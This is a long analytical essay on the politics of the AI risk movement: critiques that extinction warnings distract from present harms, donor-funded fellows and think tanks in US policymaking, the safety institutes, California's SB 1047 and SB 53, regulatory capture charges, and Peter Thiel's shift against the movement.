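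Brennan argues that Torres confuses what a debate takes for granted with what each participant believes. Many effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman or settle space. Torres also asks what people would refuse to do if they thought a future paradise depended on them. Brennan replies that Torres has found little evidence of anyone acting on the alarming thought experiments that philosophers in these groups discuss. Brennan thinks the real disagreement is about facts, because people who expect AI to threaten everyone within 30 years will worry about it more than about climate change, whether or not they accept longtermism.

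Sam Bankman-Fried is a difficult case for this defence. Brennan notes that effective altruists condemned his fraud and that every large movement includes people who do evil. But Bankman-Fried had justified his whole career by the good his money would do, so he looks like at least one example of the reasoning Torres fears. Brennan wrote for Asterisk, a magazine with ties to effective altruism, and is no more neutral than Torres.

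James Hughes and Eli Sennesh object to the term TESCREAL from the political left. Bungacast's *Are we living in fast times* (2025), a podcast interview with both men, links to their article *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They argue that the term groups together philosophies that contradict one another, and they regard the claim that these philosophies are the project of a Silicon Valley elite as a conspiracy theory. They want the left to offer its own hopeful vision of technology. Hughes is a prominent transhumanist, so he has a personal stake in the argument, but there is little reason to think he speaks for the billionaires.

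The objections are mostly right when the label is used to trace money. Andreessen and MIRI want opposite policies, so a label that fits both cannot be used to predict what either will fund. Gebru and Torres attribute tens of billions of dollars to the bundle, but that total includes a great deal spent on building AI as fast as possible. Using it to measure the AI risk movement's wealth would mean counting its opponents' money. Hinton and Bengio, who did more than most to make the warnings respectable in 2023, did not come to them through any of the seven groups. The shared history may still help explain what some early members found important and what they overlooked.

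### Whether talk of extinction distracts from present harms

In June 2023 Gebru also made a charge that does not depend on the acronym, describing extinction talk as a diversion created by people who were themselves investing heavily in AI. The same month, the journal Nature published an editorial telling readers to stop discussing "tomorrow's AI doomsday" while AI was already doing harm.

Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, turn the complaint into a formal argument. Its first premise is that talk of extinction has four effects:

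1. It increases hype and investment.
2. It helps technology executives dominate the policy debate while they argue for self-regulation.
3. It lets AI companies direct discussion toward future risks.
4. It leads politicians to write laws for future AI.

The second premise is that anything with these effects distracts people from the real harms of current AI. If both premises are true, the conclusion follows. One of the paper's seven authors, Risto Uuk, works for FLI, but critics would recognise the paper's version of the argument.

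Swoboda and colleagues accept that investment rose. Funding for generative AI, the kind that produces text and images, reached $25.2 billion in 2023, nearly eight times the 2022 figure. They find no evidence that fear of extinction caused the increase, and think a simpler explanation is that ChatGPT separately attracted investors and frightened the public. They also point out that more investment could pay for work on present harms as well as future ones.

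On the second effect, they answer that academics, politicians, philanthropists and people from civil society signed the extinction statement alongside the executives. This reply is weaker, because a list of people who agreed with a sentence is little evidence of who has access to officials.

Critics have better evidence for the third effect. The leading AI companies publish frameworks that set out which test results would lead them to add safeguards or withhold a model. *Whose Safety?* finds that these mostly cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Most, though not Nvidia's or Cohere's, contain no threshold for discrimination, such as a model treating Black applicants for housing worse than white ones. This gap has practical consequences because the frameworks affect which tests companies build. But such thresholds suit some harms better than others. A company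 can sensibly withhold a model that helps people make a virus, whereas biased hiring software may need ordinary discrimination law and regular audits.

At least one group of legislators considered the fourth effect and resisted it. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* (2024) reports that a committee of the UK House of Lords called apocalyptic fears exaggerated and said they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers, such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. The committee added that nobody could rule out a catastrophe. One committee is weak evidence about legislatures in general, but it shows that politicians can consider the extinction argument without neglecting other dangers.

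The same article's more basic objection is that rich countries' fear of future suffering encourages investment in a digital economy whose harms fall on poorer countries. It mentions organised disinformation in Kenya, a harm that people there already know and that predates large language models.

Critics of *Nature*'s editorial have replied that it gets the ethics of risk wrong. *Big bang, low bar* (2024) argues that the worse a disaster would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. A homeowner may ignore a 1% chance of a broken window but should not ignore a 1% chance that the gas boiler will explode. This is a good reason for somebody to study extinction, but it does not settle how much attention the subject should get, since an editor or minister who applied the rule to every conceivable disaster would have no time for anything else.

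### Whether the warnings advertised the products

A company that calls its product dangerous also implies that the product is powerful. Since 2023, critics have suspected that executives give such warnings for this reason, or at least find them easier to give because of it. The philosopher David Thorstad adds that companies can use talk of existential risk to appear responsible, which relieves the pressure on them to deal with the harm they are already causing.

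The dates count against the claim that the warnings created the demand. ChatGPT had its 100 million users before either public letter appeared. Microsoft announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI in January 2023, and Google bought its stake in Anthropic in late 2022. Advertising would also be a strange motive for MIRI, which sells nothing and wants the companies to stop.

Thorstad's version is more plausible because it needs less evidence. Altman could believe that AI might kill everyone and still notice that saying so made OpenAI look both important and conscientious. His signature is equally consistent with sincerity and salesmanship. Accepting a demand that went against OpenAI's interests, such as the six-month pause, would have revealed more about his motives.

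### The experiments by Hoes and Gilardi

Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested whether reading about extinction makes people care less about the harms of existing AI. In 2024 they ran three online experiments with 10,800 different people recruited through Prolific, a service that pays people to answer surveys. The samples were balanced by gender and ideology. The first study, in February, had 3,000 Americans, the second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans.

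Each study divided participants into four groups. One read five headlines, with short introductions, about AI as a threat to human existence. Another read five about immediate harms, such as bias and misinformation, a third read five about AI's benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in tone would not affect the results.

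Participants then rated existential risks, immediate risks and benefits on whether AI could cause each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be. Not every study asked all of these questions. The table shows how reading the extinction headlines changed the ratings relevant to the distraction claim.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
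| AI's capability to cause existential harm, 1 to 5 | +0.28* | none | +0.25* |
| The same, 1 to 10 | none | none | +0.31 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm, 1 to 5 | +0.18* | none | +0.12 |
| The same, 1 to 10 | none | none | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | none | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm, 1 to 10 | none | −0.42 | +0.11 |

An asterisk marks a result that remained statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. The correction matters because the researchers had registered 69 hypotheses in advance, and a few of that many would probably look significant by chance.

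The headlines made people more worried about extinction, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. If anything, they also raised concern about immediate harm, whereas the distraction claim implies they would lower it. In the third study, all groups still thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

One result in the second study supports the critics. People who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This drop is clear without the correction, but with it just misses the usual threshold (P = 0.051, against 0.05). The third study did not find the drop. Its estimate was slightly positive, with a margin of error of roughly 0.3 points either way, judging by the published P value. That makes a fall of 0.42 points very unlikely in that study's population, but does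 not rule out a fall of 0.1. The third study was also not an exact repeat. It had no British participants, and it asked each person to rate every statement about each kind of outcome, whereas the earlier studies had picked one statement of each kind at random.

Hoes and Gilardi reasonably conclude that the evidence for distraction is inconsistent, though their title is a little stronger than their results. The experiments also measure the effect of a few minutes' reading, so they do not show what happens to people who see such headlines every week for years.

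Participants could also give every risk a ten, whereas newspapers have limited space on the front page and a legislature that spends its spring on one bill may have no time for another. The first two studies did ask people to rank outcomes, which is closer to the choices that institutions face, but the article's main results are all ratings. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly argues that the experiments are evidence against a simple effect on individuals but do not show what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

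### What happened to work on present harms

Counts of conference papers give partial evidence of where institutions' attention went. Ethics papers in the *Whose Safety?* collection rose from 318 in 2020 to 1,213 in 2025, faster than the conferences grew. Safety research still overtook ethics, which fell to 4.2% of papers at the general machine-learning and language conferences in 2025, against 6.4% for safety. Ethics researchers at those conferences could reasonably feel crowded out even though their field was growing.

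Safety researchers have not taken up much of the ethics agenda either. Only 11% of safety papers mention harm to people or social groups in their abstracts, compared with 78% of ethics papers. None of the 2,182 safety papers names Black communities. Some of this is because the study usually classified work on social bias as ethics. But only 3 of 254 papers on racial harm used the vocabulary of safety to describe their subject.

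Few people are in a position to bring the two fields together. Roytburg and Miller found that 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics researchers. When they removed the 400 best-connected authors from their network, the share of collaborations that stayed within one field rose from 83.1% to 90.7%. They also report a complaint from the safety side that ethics researchers' calls for justice are often too general for an engineer to act on.

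Whether the movement's donors took money away from work on present harms depends on what they would otherwise have funded. Moskovitz and Tallinn had been giving to causes such as global health and existential risk, so their AI grants more likely replaced spending on malaria nets or pandemic research than on studies of biased software. Diversion is more plausible at government funders and universities, which have to divide a budget between the two fields, and for resources that money cannot easily expand, such as a minister's time.

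## Funded experts in government and the charge of capture, 2022 to 2025

When ChatGPT appeared, few ministers or members of Congress employed anyone who understood large language models. The AI risk movement's donors had paid for AI policy research since 2019, and by 2023 some of the people they funded worked in the offices drafting AI rules.

### How a grant reaches a government office

The Horizon Institute for Public Service, a Washington nonprofit, prepares people with technical backgrounds, mostly in AI and biotechnology, for jobs in policy. According to the Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Can a Nonprofit Help Lawmakers Understand A.I.?* (2023), fellows spend about ten weeks learning part-time how Washington works and how to write for officials. They then talk to Senate offices, committees, federal departments and think tanks, and work full-time for a year or two at one that wants them.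 Horizon pays them, so the office gets an adviser for free. In 2023 most fellows earned $105,000 a year. Horizon has more recently advertised salaries from $78,000 to more than $190,000.

The fellow and the host office decide what the fellow works on, and many fellows later get permanent jobs in government. Founders Pledge, which recommends Horizon to donors, reports in *Horizon Institute for Public Service* that everyone who has completed the fellowship has stayed in policy or public service. If so, a donor who pays a fellow's salary for one year may affect who holds a government job for the next ten years.

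Think tanks study subjects before officials need to know about them, and officials who suddenly have to act tend to use whatever research already exists. The clearest example is US policy on computer chips. Jason Matheny founded the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University in 2019, and its staff published detailed studies of the companies and machines needed to make advanced chips. The Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reports that Open Philanthropy gave CSET $97 million between 2019 and 2021, almost all its funding. Matheny worked in the Biden White House from March 2021 to June 2022 and brought in Benjamin Buchanan from CSET to help with AI policy. In October 2022 the United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China, and the news site Semafor later called Buchanan one of the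 policy's key architects.

Georgetown paid Buchanan's government salary, and the federal government reimbursed the university every month. Open Philanthropy did not pay the salary, but its grants had helped fund the research centre where he built his reputation. He told the Washington Examiner that he had followed every ethics rule and answered only to the president and senior White House staff.

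Many people outside CSET also wanted the controls. A government commission led by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, recommended limits on chipmaking equipment in 2021, and politicians in both parties wanted to slow China's military progress. CSET's experts therefore probably affected the details of the controls more than the decision to adopt them. The Trump administration rescinded a later rule that would have extended the controls to most of the world, and has since allowed Nvidia to sell China some advanced chips.

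### Politico's reports on the fellowships

In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was funding the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in Congress, federal agencies and think tanks. *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023) summarises where they worked. Senators Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three main allies of Senate majority leader Chuck Schumer on AI legislation, each had a fellow working on AI or a closely related subject. Richard Blumenthal, who was proposing to require licences for AI companies, had a fellow who had come straight from OpenAI. Others worked at the departments of Defense, Homeland Security and State, and for the House and Senate committees that handle science and technology.

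Politico's sources complained that the fellows would steer Congress towards distant dangers and away from rules on existing harms, and that this would benefit AI companies with ties to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy had funded OpenAI, and Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic. Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, called the fellowship arrangement a conflict of interest.

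Politico documented the placements and the funding, but no case of a donor instructing a fellow or a fellow writing a clause to benefit a donor. Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, told The Chronicle of Philanthropy that his organisation takes no policy positions and refuses money from donors who want particular policy outcomes. Open Philanthropy had provided almost $3 million for the 2022 class, and he said he had run the project independently even while Open Philanthropy housed it. Open Philanthropy's spokesman similarly told Politico that Horizon's founders had worked as Open Philanthropy consultants only until they could set up a legal entity. Zwetsloot added that some former employees of AI companies are quite critical of those companies.

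These answers address whether donors give orders, which few critics alleged, but not what kind of people the fellowship attracts and selects. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* found two fellows whose profiles mention work on export controls, which many effective altruists support. Senator Jim Banks, a Republican, hosted a fellow before introducing a bill to give American buyers priority for advanced chips. His office did not say whether the fellow had worked on the bill, and Congress left it out of the final defence act that year. A source close to Horizon told the newspaper that fellows disagree about export controls and effective altruism, and some have published essays against heavy regulation. By the newspaper's count, nine fellows had worked in Republican congressional offices and six in Democratic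 ones.

Horizon also says that its many donors span the political spectrum. They include a Lonsdale family fund, apparently that of Joe Lonsdale, who co-founded the defence company Palantir with Peter Thiel. But Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, Good Ventures, gave Horizon $11.8 million in 2023, more than four times what Horizon spent in its first year as an independent nonprofit. The donors behind its 2024 funding are harder to identify. Grantable's *Horizon Institute for Public Service* lists $7.5 million from National Philanthropic Trust and $3.4 million from Vanguard Charitable, both of which manage donor-advised funds.

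Politico reported in December 2023 that technology companies had paid for AI fellows too. Microsoft, Google and others funded them through the American Association for the Advancement of Science, according to The Asia Business Daily's *MS and Google Allegedly Bypass Salary Payments to AI Researchers*. Akin Gump's *Senator Offices Appoint Technical AI Advisors* (2023) lists where six of these fellows worked, including the offices of Heinrich and Rounds. Each senator therefore had one adviser funded by the movement's largest donor and another whose programme took money from the industry.

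These senators' later actions are a better test of the capture charge than the offices where the fellows worked. In May 2024, Schumer and his three allies published a plan for AI that called for $32 billion a year in federal research spending and left most decisions about regulation to committees. Blumenthal's licensing proposal never became law. If the fellows were meant to win strict federal rules on advanced AI, they had failed by the end of 2025. They may still have influenced smaller matters, such as the questions asked at a hearing, but that influence is much harder to trace.

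### The study of an "epistemic community"

*Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety*, a 2024 paper by Shazeda Ahmed and four colleagues, examined how the movement came to have such experts to offer. They called the movement an "epistemic community", a term the political scientist Peter Haas popularised in 1992. Haas argued that such networks have authority because their expertise is recognised, and that officials rely on them most when facing a problem they do not understand. He had in mind groups such as the scientists who studied the ozone layer, so the term is not an accusation.

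Ahmed and colleagues first trace how effective altruism, concern about existential risk and AI safety brought separate groups together. They then analyse four activities through which the community recruits people and produces knowledge:

- Career advisers and web forums draw in newcomers and teach them the community's vocabulary.
- Forecasters estimate when powerful AI will arrive and how likely it is to cause a disaster.
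- Researchers turn the community's concerns into technical problems and publish papers on them.
- Prize competitions attract outsiders to questions that a funder has chosen.

Forecasting, career advice, competitions and research support one another. A student who reads an alarming forecast on a forum may ask a career adviser for help, enter a competition, and then write a paper that later forecasters cite. The same few funders may pay for every stage. The FTX Future Fund, for example, offered up to $1.5 million in 2022 for arguments that would change its views on AI. A funder that offers such a prize rewards disagreement, but it still chooses the question and judges the answers.

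The study is good evidence of how the community works but weaker evidence of its power. Ahmed and colleagues chose not to examine parallel communities in depth, so they cannot show that this one is more closed than AI ethics or academic economics. They infer influence on policy mainly from members' jobs in industry, universities and policy organisations, which do not show whether any decision would have gone differently without them.

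The study appeared in a special issue of *First Monday* alongside Gebru and Torres's paper on TESCREAL. Tech Policy Press' *Resisting AI and the Consolidation of Power* quotes the editors' view that a small group of industrialists limits what people can say in mainstream computer science. Writers with very different sympathies have also noticed that AI safety is insular. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by building their own intellectual world outside universities, AI safety researchers avoided academia's problems but perhaps lost some of its strengths.

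*Whose Safety?* goes further than Ahmed and colleagues, claiming that money and political influence drew governments' attention away from harms people already suffer. Its data concern conference papers, however, and an increase in their number cannot show why a government changed its policy.

The Bull Moose Project's *The $43 Billion Machine* alleges that the think tanks around Moskovitz are "captive" and give the advice their funders want. Just Security compared the advice that organisations sent the Trump administration for its 2025 AI Action Plan. CSET, like Google, urged the government to avoid duplicate rules from different agencies. The Center for a New American Security, another recipient of Open Philanthropy's money, wanted the armed forces to take "full advantage" of AI, subject to rigorous testing. Neither recommendation sounds like it came from a movement trying to stop AI, though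 one set of submissions is a small sample.

### Bletchley and the safety institutes

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, held the first international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The movement wanted governments to recognise the risk of catastrophe and act on it, and some of its members wanted a pause. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They also agreed to support an international scientific report, which Yoshua Bengio went on to lead. Neither commitment was binding. At the next summit, in Seoul, 16 companies made a voluntary promise to publish frameworks for handling severe risks.

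Sunak had his own reasons. He wanted Britain to lead the world in AI regulation, and he had met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six months earlier. More than 100 trade unions, charities and other groups complained that the summit had shut out the people AI was already affecting.

The movement gained more from Britain's AI Safety Institute, which grew out of a government taskforce with a budget of £100 million. That was more than the whole field spent in 2024, although the budget covered more than one year. The taskforce's chairman, the investor Ian Hogarth, had publicly warned against a race to "God-like AI". The taskforce worked with the team from the Alignment Research Center that had tested GPT-4, and with Faculty, the company to which Tallinn had donated cryptocurrency. Earlier donations had helped pay for the staff and methods these groups already had when the government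 needed testers at short notice, so the institute is probably the best example of grants leading to influence.

The US AI Safety Institute began inside the government's standards agency with about $10 million. Paul Christiano, who founded the Alignment Research Center, became its head of AI safety, and OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let the institute test their models. In October 2024 more than 60 companies and nonprofits, including Google, Meta and Microsoft, asked Congress to give it a permanent legal basis, but Congress did not. The companies had a practical reason to ask, because one federal tester would suit them better than dozens of state regulators.

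The American and British governments moved away from the word "safety" in 2025. At the Paris summit that February, Vice President JD Vance said he had come to talk about AI's opportunities instead of its safety, and both countries declined to sign the final declaration. Britain renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and dropped bias and free speech from its work. The Trump administration renamed the American institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Both institutes still test whether models can help with weapons and cyberattacks, so the AI risk movement's priorities survived better than those of researchers who study discrimination.

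### Biden's executive order

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on October 30, 2023. It required companies to tell the government when they were training a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, how they protected it from theft, and what their safety tests had found. No model then available was publicly known to have used that much computing power. People in the movement had long suggested computing power as a trigger for oversight, because giant data centres are hard to hide. Many also wanted licences, which the order did not require.

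RAND, a large research organisation that Matheny had led since 2022, helped write this part of the order. In a letter to Matheny published by the Senate Commerce Committee (2024), Senator Ted Cruz cites Politico's report that RAND staff gave the White House "substantial" written drafts. He adds that the order included all six recommendations that a RAND official had made to Congress that September, and that Open Philanthropy gave RAND $16 million in 2023. A RAND spokesperson had described its contribution as initial recommendations for some provisions.

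The drafts are fairly strong evidence that an organisation with the movement's funding shaped the order's text. The six matching recommendations are weaker evidence, because the White House had been working on the order since at least July, and the RAND official may have been recommending to Congress what RAND had already discussed with the White House. Some of Cruz's other claims are wrong. He calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of the AI companies, though its money came mainly from Facebook shares. He also describes Matheny as a current member of the trust that helps to choose Anthropic's board, but Matheny had left the trust in December 2023. Matheny was still a member when Biden signed the order, however, so the concern about a conflict of interest was reasonable.

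RAND's part was also a small piece of the order, which was the longest executive order ever written, according to a Brookings assessment cited in Pirate Wires' *Biden's AI Policy Team*. Civil rights groups and unions had pressed for its sections on discrimination and work, and the largest AI companies had already promised in July to test their models before release. President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, less than 15 months after Biden signed it.

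### California's SB 1047

SB 1047 is the clearest test, because the movement openly sponsored it. State senator Scott Wiener introduced the bill in February 2024 with the backing of the political arm of the Center for AI Safety and two other groups. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to write and follow a safety plan, be able to shut the models down, and hire outside auditors. The state could have sued a company whose carelessness led to mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

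Hinton, Bengio, Elon Musk and the actors' union SAG-AFTRA supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz opposed it, as did Nancy Pelosi and several other Democrats in Congress. Anthropic asked for changes, received several, and wrote that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. Wiener dropped a proposed regulator and the state's power to seek penalties before harm occurred. The legislature passed the bill by wide margins, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29, 2024. He objected that it covered only large, expensive models and so could miss smaller ones that were equally dangerous.

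Exactly a year later Newsom signed a milder law by Wiener, SB 53. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks, report serious incidents and protect whistleblowers, but not to hire an auditor. Anthropic endorsed it three weeks before he signed. The movement had lost the stronger bill to an industry campaign, but SB 53 gave it some of what it wanted. *Whose Safety?* lists California's 2025 policy among its signs that catastrophic risk has displaced harm to the public as a concern, but Newsom also signed a law on companion chatbots two weeks after SB 53. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, though his order could not repeal SB 53 by itself.

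### The charge of regulatory capture

Regulatory capture is the bending of public rules to serve a private interest. In AI, the argument is that the cost of obeying rules falls hardest on small companies. If a safety report costs $5 million, a company with $5 billion in revenue spends 0.1% of it on the report, while a start-up with $5 million spends everything it has. An established company could therefore gain from an expensive rule that keeps out competitors. Critics could cite Sam Altman, who told a Senate committee in May 2023 that the government should license the most powerful AI systems.

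Marc Andreessen developed the argument a few weeks later. He borrowed an old story about the American ban on alcohol, which Baptists supported on principle and bootleggers supported because it made them rich. In his version, the Baptists are sincere believers in AI risk, the bootleggers are company heads who want protection from competition, and the bootleggers usually win. This argument doesn't require anyone in the movement to be dishonest. Andreessen also had a stake in the outcome, since his firm owned shares in many start-ups that AI regulation might burden.

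In October 2025 David Sacks accused Anthropic on X of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", and held it principally responsible for a frenzy of state regulation that was hurting start-ups. He was answering an essay in which Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark described his fear of the systems the industry was building. Dario Amodei replied a week later that Anthropic preferred a single federal standard and had supported SB 53 because Congress had not passed one. He pointed out that the law exempts companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue from its main duties, and that start-ups are among Anthropic's best customers.

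Amodei's argument about SB 53 is stronger than Sacks's, because a law that exempts small companies is a poor way to keep them out of the market. Sacks also overstated Anthropic's role, since state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, many of them about deepfakes, chatbots or hiring software. SB 1047 is even harder to explain as capture, because the richest companies in the industry fought it.

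The charge of capture is stronger for licences, which would directly limit market entry, and for chip export controls. Anthropic urged the Trump administration to keep the controls, which make it harder for Chinese competitors to train models. The company can both believe that the controls protect national security and profit from them, and neither motive is evidence of whether they are good policy.

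Capture can also prevent a rule from being made. Sacks is a venture capitalist whose firm held many investments in AI while he advised the president. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reports that Sacks, who had left office by then, and Mark Zuckerberg played a key role in lobbying Trump not to sign an order on AI. This lobbying is at least as good an example of private interests affecting public rules as Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53.

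### What each side spent

The available figures cover different years and kinds of spending.

| Money | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Federal lobbying by Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft | 2022 | nearly $69 million |
| Open Philanthropy's grants to CSET | 2019 to 2021 | $97 million |
| Open Philanthropy's grants to RAND | 2023 | $16 million |
| Good Ventures' grants to Horizon | 2023 | $11.8 million |
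| Federal lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic | 2023 | $0.5 million |
| Federal lobbying by OpenAI and Anthropic | 2024 | $2.5 million |

The 2023 grants to RAND and Horizon come to $27.8 million, about 40% of what the five technology companies spent on lobbying the year before. The companies' total includes lobbying on taxes, privacy and competition, so their spending on AI alone was lower. The total leaves out their state lobbying, their gifts to think tanks and spending by their trade associations. Some of the grants paid for work on biotechnology, and some were probably meant to last several years.

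A fellow also works in the office every day and may see each draft, whereas a lobbyist argues for a client and then leaves. Fifteen fellows, the number the Washington Examiner counted in congressional offices, would cost about $1.6 million a year at Horizon's 2023 salary, or 2% of what the five companies spent on lobbying. US tax law limits lobbying by charities, but training staff and publishing research do not usually count as lobbying. The movement could therefore buy a good deal of access cheaply in 2022 and 2023, when most AI companies had barely started to lobby.

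The industry has since found similar ways to reach staff. Sludge's *AI Lobbyists Are Flying Congressional Staffers Around the Country on Luxury Trips* (2026) describes a nonprofit filled with lobbyists for companies such as OpenAI that paid for aides to tour AI companies in San Francisco, Los Angeles and London. Shaw's *Staffers Drafting Federal AI Bill Took Industry-Funded Trip to Visit Tech Giants* (2026) reports that a dozen aides flew to Austin to meet Google, Nvidia and other companies that wanted Congress to override state AI laws. The trip's sponsor was tied to the Information Technology Industry Council, the trade association that helped organise the 2024 appeal for a permanent American safety institute.

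## Thiel opposes the movement and invests in AI companies, 2015 to 2026

Peter Thiel helped the Singularity Institute through its poorest years. By 2026 he was telling audiences that effective altruists and AI safety campaigners were preparing the way for the Antichrist. That February his venture capital firm, Founders Fund, invested a reported $1.25 billion in Anthropic, whose founders have long-standing ties to effective altruists.

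### How Thiel explains his change of mind

Thiel's own account comes from talks and interviews he gave years later. In a talk in late 2022, he recalled that the institute's people had said they were building a general AI and making sure it would be friendly. Around 2015, he said, he realised that they no longer seemed to be working very hard on building it and had become gloomy about where the technology was going. He said they had turned from transhumanists into Luddites in about 15 years.

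Part of Thiel's account fits the record, because building an AI was still the institute's stated purpose when he first gave money. But the institute was already worried about extinction by then, and it turned to mathematical research in 2013. Thiel either noticed the change late or remembers the break as later and sharper than it was. *Thiel on AI & Racing with China*, a post on LessWrong, says he was still on good terms with the movement in 2013, when he spoke at the first Effective Altruism summit. The post adds that he has probably had little to do with that scene for about a decade since.

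Thiel's opinion of technology seems to have changed less than his opinion of the institute. *The Billionaires Are Abandoning Humanity* (Heer, 2025), a hostile essay on an interview Thiel gave The New York Times, describes his belief that Western science and growth have stagnated since the 1970s. Thiel says he was debating this with Eric Schmidt in 2012. Someone who believed this had good reason to fund people who promised the most powerful technology ever, and to lose interest when they began asking everyone else not to build it.

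Keach Hagey's biography of Sam Altman, *The Optimist* (2025), recounts a warning Thiel gave Altman about Yudkowsky's influence at OpenAI. The Decoder's *Peter Thiel reportedly warned Sam Altman about AI safety conflicts*, which relays a Wall Street Journal article based on the book, places the conversation at a private dinner in Los Angeles shortly before OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023. Thiel told Altman that Yudkowsky had "programmed half the people in your company to believe in that stuff". Altman brushed this off, pointing out that Elon Musk, who had raised similar alarms, had left OpenAI in 2018. The account relies on someone's memory of the dinner, and Altman's dismissal made the warning look better than it might have otherwise.

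Later events give Thiel's claim only limited support. The directors had complaints about safety procedures, but they also had evidence that Altman had set employees against one another and misinformed the board. More than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees then threatened to leave unless Altman came back, so even if Yudkowsky had programmed half of them, as Thiel claimed, very few acted on it.

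Thiel was more generous to the movement in an October 2024 interview with the Hoover Institution, a think tank at Stanford. He said that the effective altruists "are winning the argument" over AI in Silicon Valley, because the technology has many dangerous uses and nobody quite knows how it will work. His example was an armed drone that must choose its own targets because an enemy can jam the link to a human operator. He dismissed the idea of a godlike machine as nonsense and put AI on a par with the internet in the late 1990s. By this account, he agreed with the movement that AI was dangerous, but he expected much less of the technology and disliked the movement's remedy.

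### The OpenAI pledge and Founders Fund's stakes

Thiel has invested in AI companies, although he described himself as allergic to AI in an interview with Atkinson, Brown and Power, *‘I’ve been allergic to AI for a long time’*.

OpenAI opened as a nonprofit in December 2015 and named Thiel among the backers who had together committed $1 billion. It later wrote that Musk had given less than $45 million and other donors more than $90 million, together roughly a seventh of the pledge. It did not say how much Thiel gave, so he may have given many millions or nothing. Any money he gave was a charitable donation and bought him no shares.

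The shares came later, through Founders Fund.

| Date | Company | Commitment | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2015 | OpenAI | Thiel's part of a joint $1 billion pledge | not public |
| April 2023 | OpenAI | Founders Fund's part of a share sale of about $300 million | not public |
| 2025 to early 2026 | OpenAI | further investment from Founders Fund's $4.6 billion growth fund | not public |
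| February 2026 | Anthropic | Founders Fund's part of a $30 billion round | reportedly $1.25 billion |

Founders Fund had planned to spend the $4.6 billion over two or three years but used it up in less than one. The Information reports that the money went to seven companies, at an average of $600 million each, or about $4.2 billion in all. *Founders Fund raises $6B after burning through $4.6B in under a year* (Dina, 2026) lists $1.25 billion for Anthropic and $1 billion for the weapons maker Anduril. That leaves about $2 billion for the other five, which included OpenAI and Cognition, which makes an AI programmer. OpenAI's share is unknown.

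The $1.25 billion figure seems to come from Bloomberg's *Thiel’s Founders Fund Raises $6 Billion in Its Largest-Ever Haul* (2026), which cited anonymous sources. Several sites repeat the figure, including Shopifreaks, whose *Peter Thiel’s Founders Fund raises $6B for its largest-ever fund* (2026) credits Bloomberg's sources. Neither company appears to have confirmed it.

Founders Fund's $1.25 billion bought about 0.33% of Anthropic, which investors valued at $380 billion including the new money. Dina puts the stake at roughly 4%, but that is the investment's share of the $30 billion round. Founders Fund was one of several firms that jointly led the round, and according to an article quoted by Briefly, a news aggregator, this was its first direct investment in Anthropic.

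If the reported sum is right, Founders Fund invested about 770 times as much in Anthropic as the Thiel Foundation has ever given MIRI. But most of a venture fund's money usually belongs to other people. Outside investors supplied $4.5 billion of the $6 billion fund that Founders Fund raised next, and Thiel and his colleagues supplied the rest.

### What the Antichrist lectures argue

Thiel first lectured on the Antichrist, the tyrant who appears before the end of the world in Christian prophecy, at the Catholic University of America in 2023. Nguyen (2026) says the private lecture series began in 2025, in *Evanghelia după Petru (Thiel)*, a Romanian version of an article in The Verge. That autumn he gave four talks in San Francisco for ACTS 17 Collective, a nonprofit that promotes Christianity among technology workers. He gave four more in Rome in March 2026 and another four in Nashville, ending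 on October 19. Somebody recorded and leaked each series.

Thiel's argument starts from a premise the AI risk movement accepts. He told the Hoover Institution that there is some truth in all the warnings about nuclear war, engineered diseases, AI weapons and damage to the environment. He follows René Girard, a French thinker he knew at Stanford, who read the Bible's prophecies as predictions of what people will do to one another once they have powerful enough technology.

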